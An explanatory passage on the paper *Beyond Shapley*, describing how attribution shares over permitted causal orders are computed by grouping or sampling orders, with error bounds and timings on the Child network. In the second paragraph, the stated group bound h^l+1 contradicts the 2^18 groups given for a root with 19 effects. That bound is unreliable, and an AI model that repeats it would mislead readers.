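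For other graphs, *Beyond Shapley* groups the permitted orders by the set of variables that comes before a given input. All orders in a group give that input the same step, so the program computes the step once and multiplies it by the number of orders in the group. If a root cause has two branches, each a chain of three variables, there are 20 permitted orders. For the middle variable of one branch, the preceding set depends only on how many variables from the other branch have already appeared. That number is 0, 1, 2 or 3 in 4, 6, 6 and 4 orders respectively, so the program computes four steps instead of 20.

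The paper gives an algorithm for trees in which every variable has at most one parent. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph and the number of groups. The paper's bound on the number of groups, $h^l+1$ for a tree of depth $h$ with $l$ leaves, grows exponentially with the number of leaves, although the paper suggests that shallow trees have few groups. For example, a root with 19 direct effects is as shallow as a branching tree can be, but each effect has $2^{18}=262{,}144$ groups, while a chain of 20 variables has only one. The groups depend only on the graph, so a program can reuse them for other predictions and for new models with the same graph.

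When there are too many groups, the program can sample from the permitted orders instead. It builds each order from the front, choosing the next variable with probability proportional to the number of ways to complete the order after it, so that all permitted orders are equally likely. Counting these completions is intractable for general graphs, but *Beyond Shapley* gives a method for polytrees that works well when no variable has many neighbours. For other graphs, the paper uses an existing algorithm based on random walks.

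The paper also bounds the error when both the sampling distribution and the predictions are approximate. If the sampling distribution is within $\varepsilon_1$ of uniform and each prediction is within $\varepsilon_2$ of its true value, then with high probability the error of a share is at most a constant times $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. The bound requires a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon_2^2$.

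Child, a standard test network, had $7.41\times10^{11}$ permitted orders after some arrows were removed to make it a polytree, but only about 2,000 groups per input on average. On an ordinary desktop computer, finding all the groups took less than a second, while drawing 1,000 orders took 1.1 seconds and drawing 30,000 took 10.8 seconds. With 1,000 orders, the estimated shares differed from the exact ones by about 8% on average, and the largest relative errors were for very small shares.

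The models in these tests were decision trees, and each prediction took little computation because the network was a polytree. In a large, densely connected network, the number of groups and the computation needed for each prediction can both grow quickly, so the program may have to estimate the predictions as well as sample the orders.
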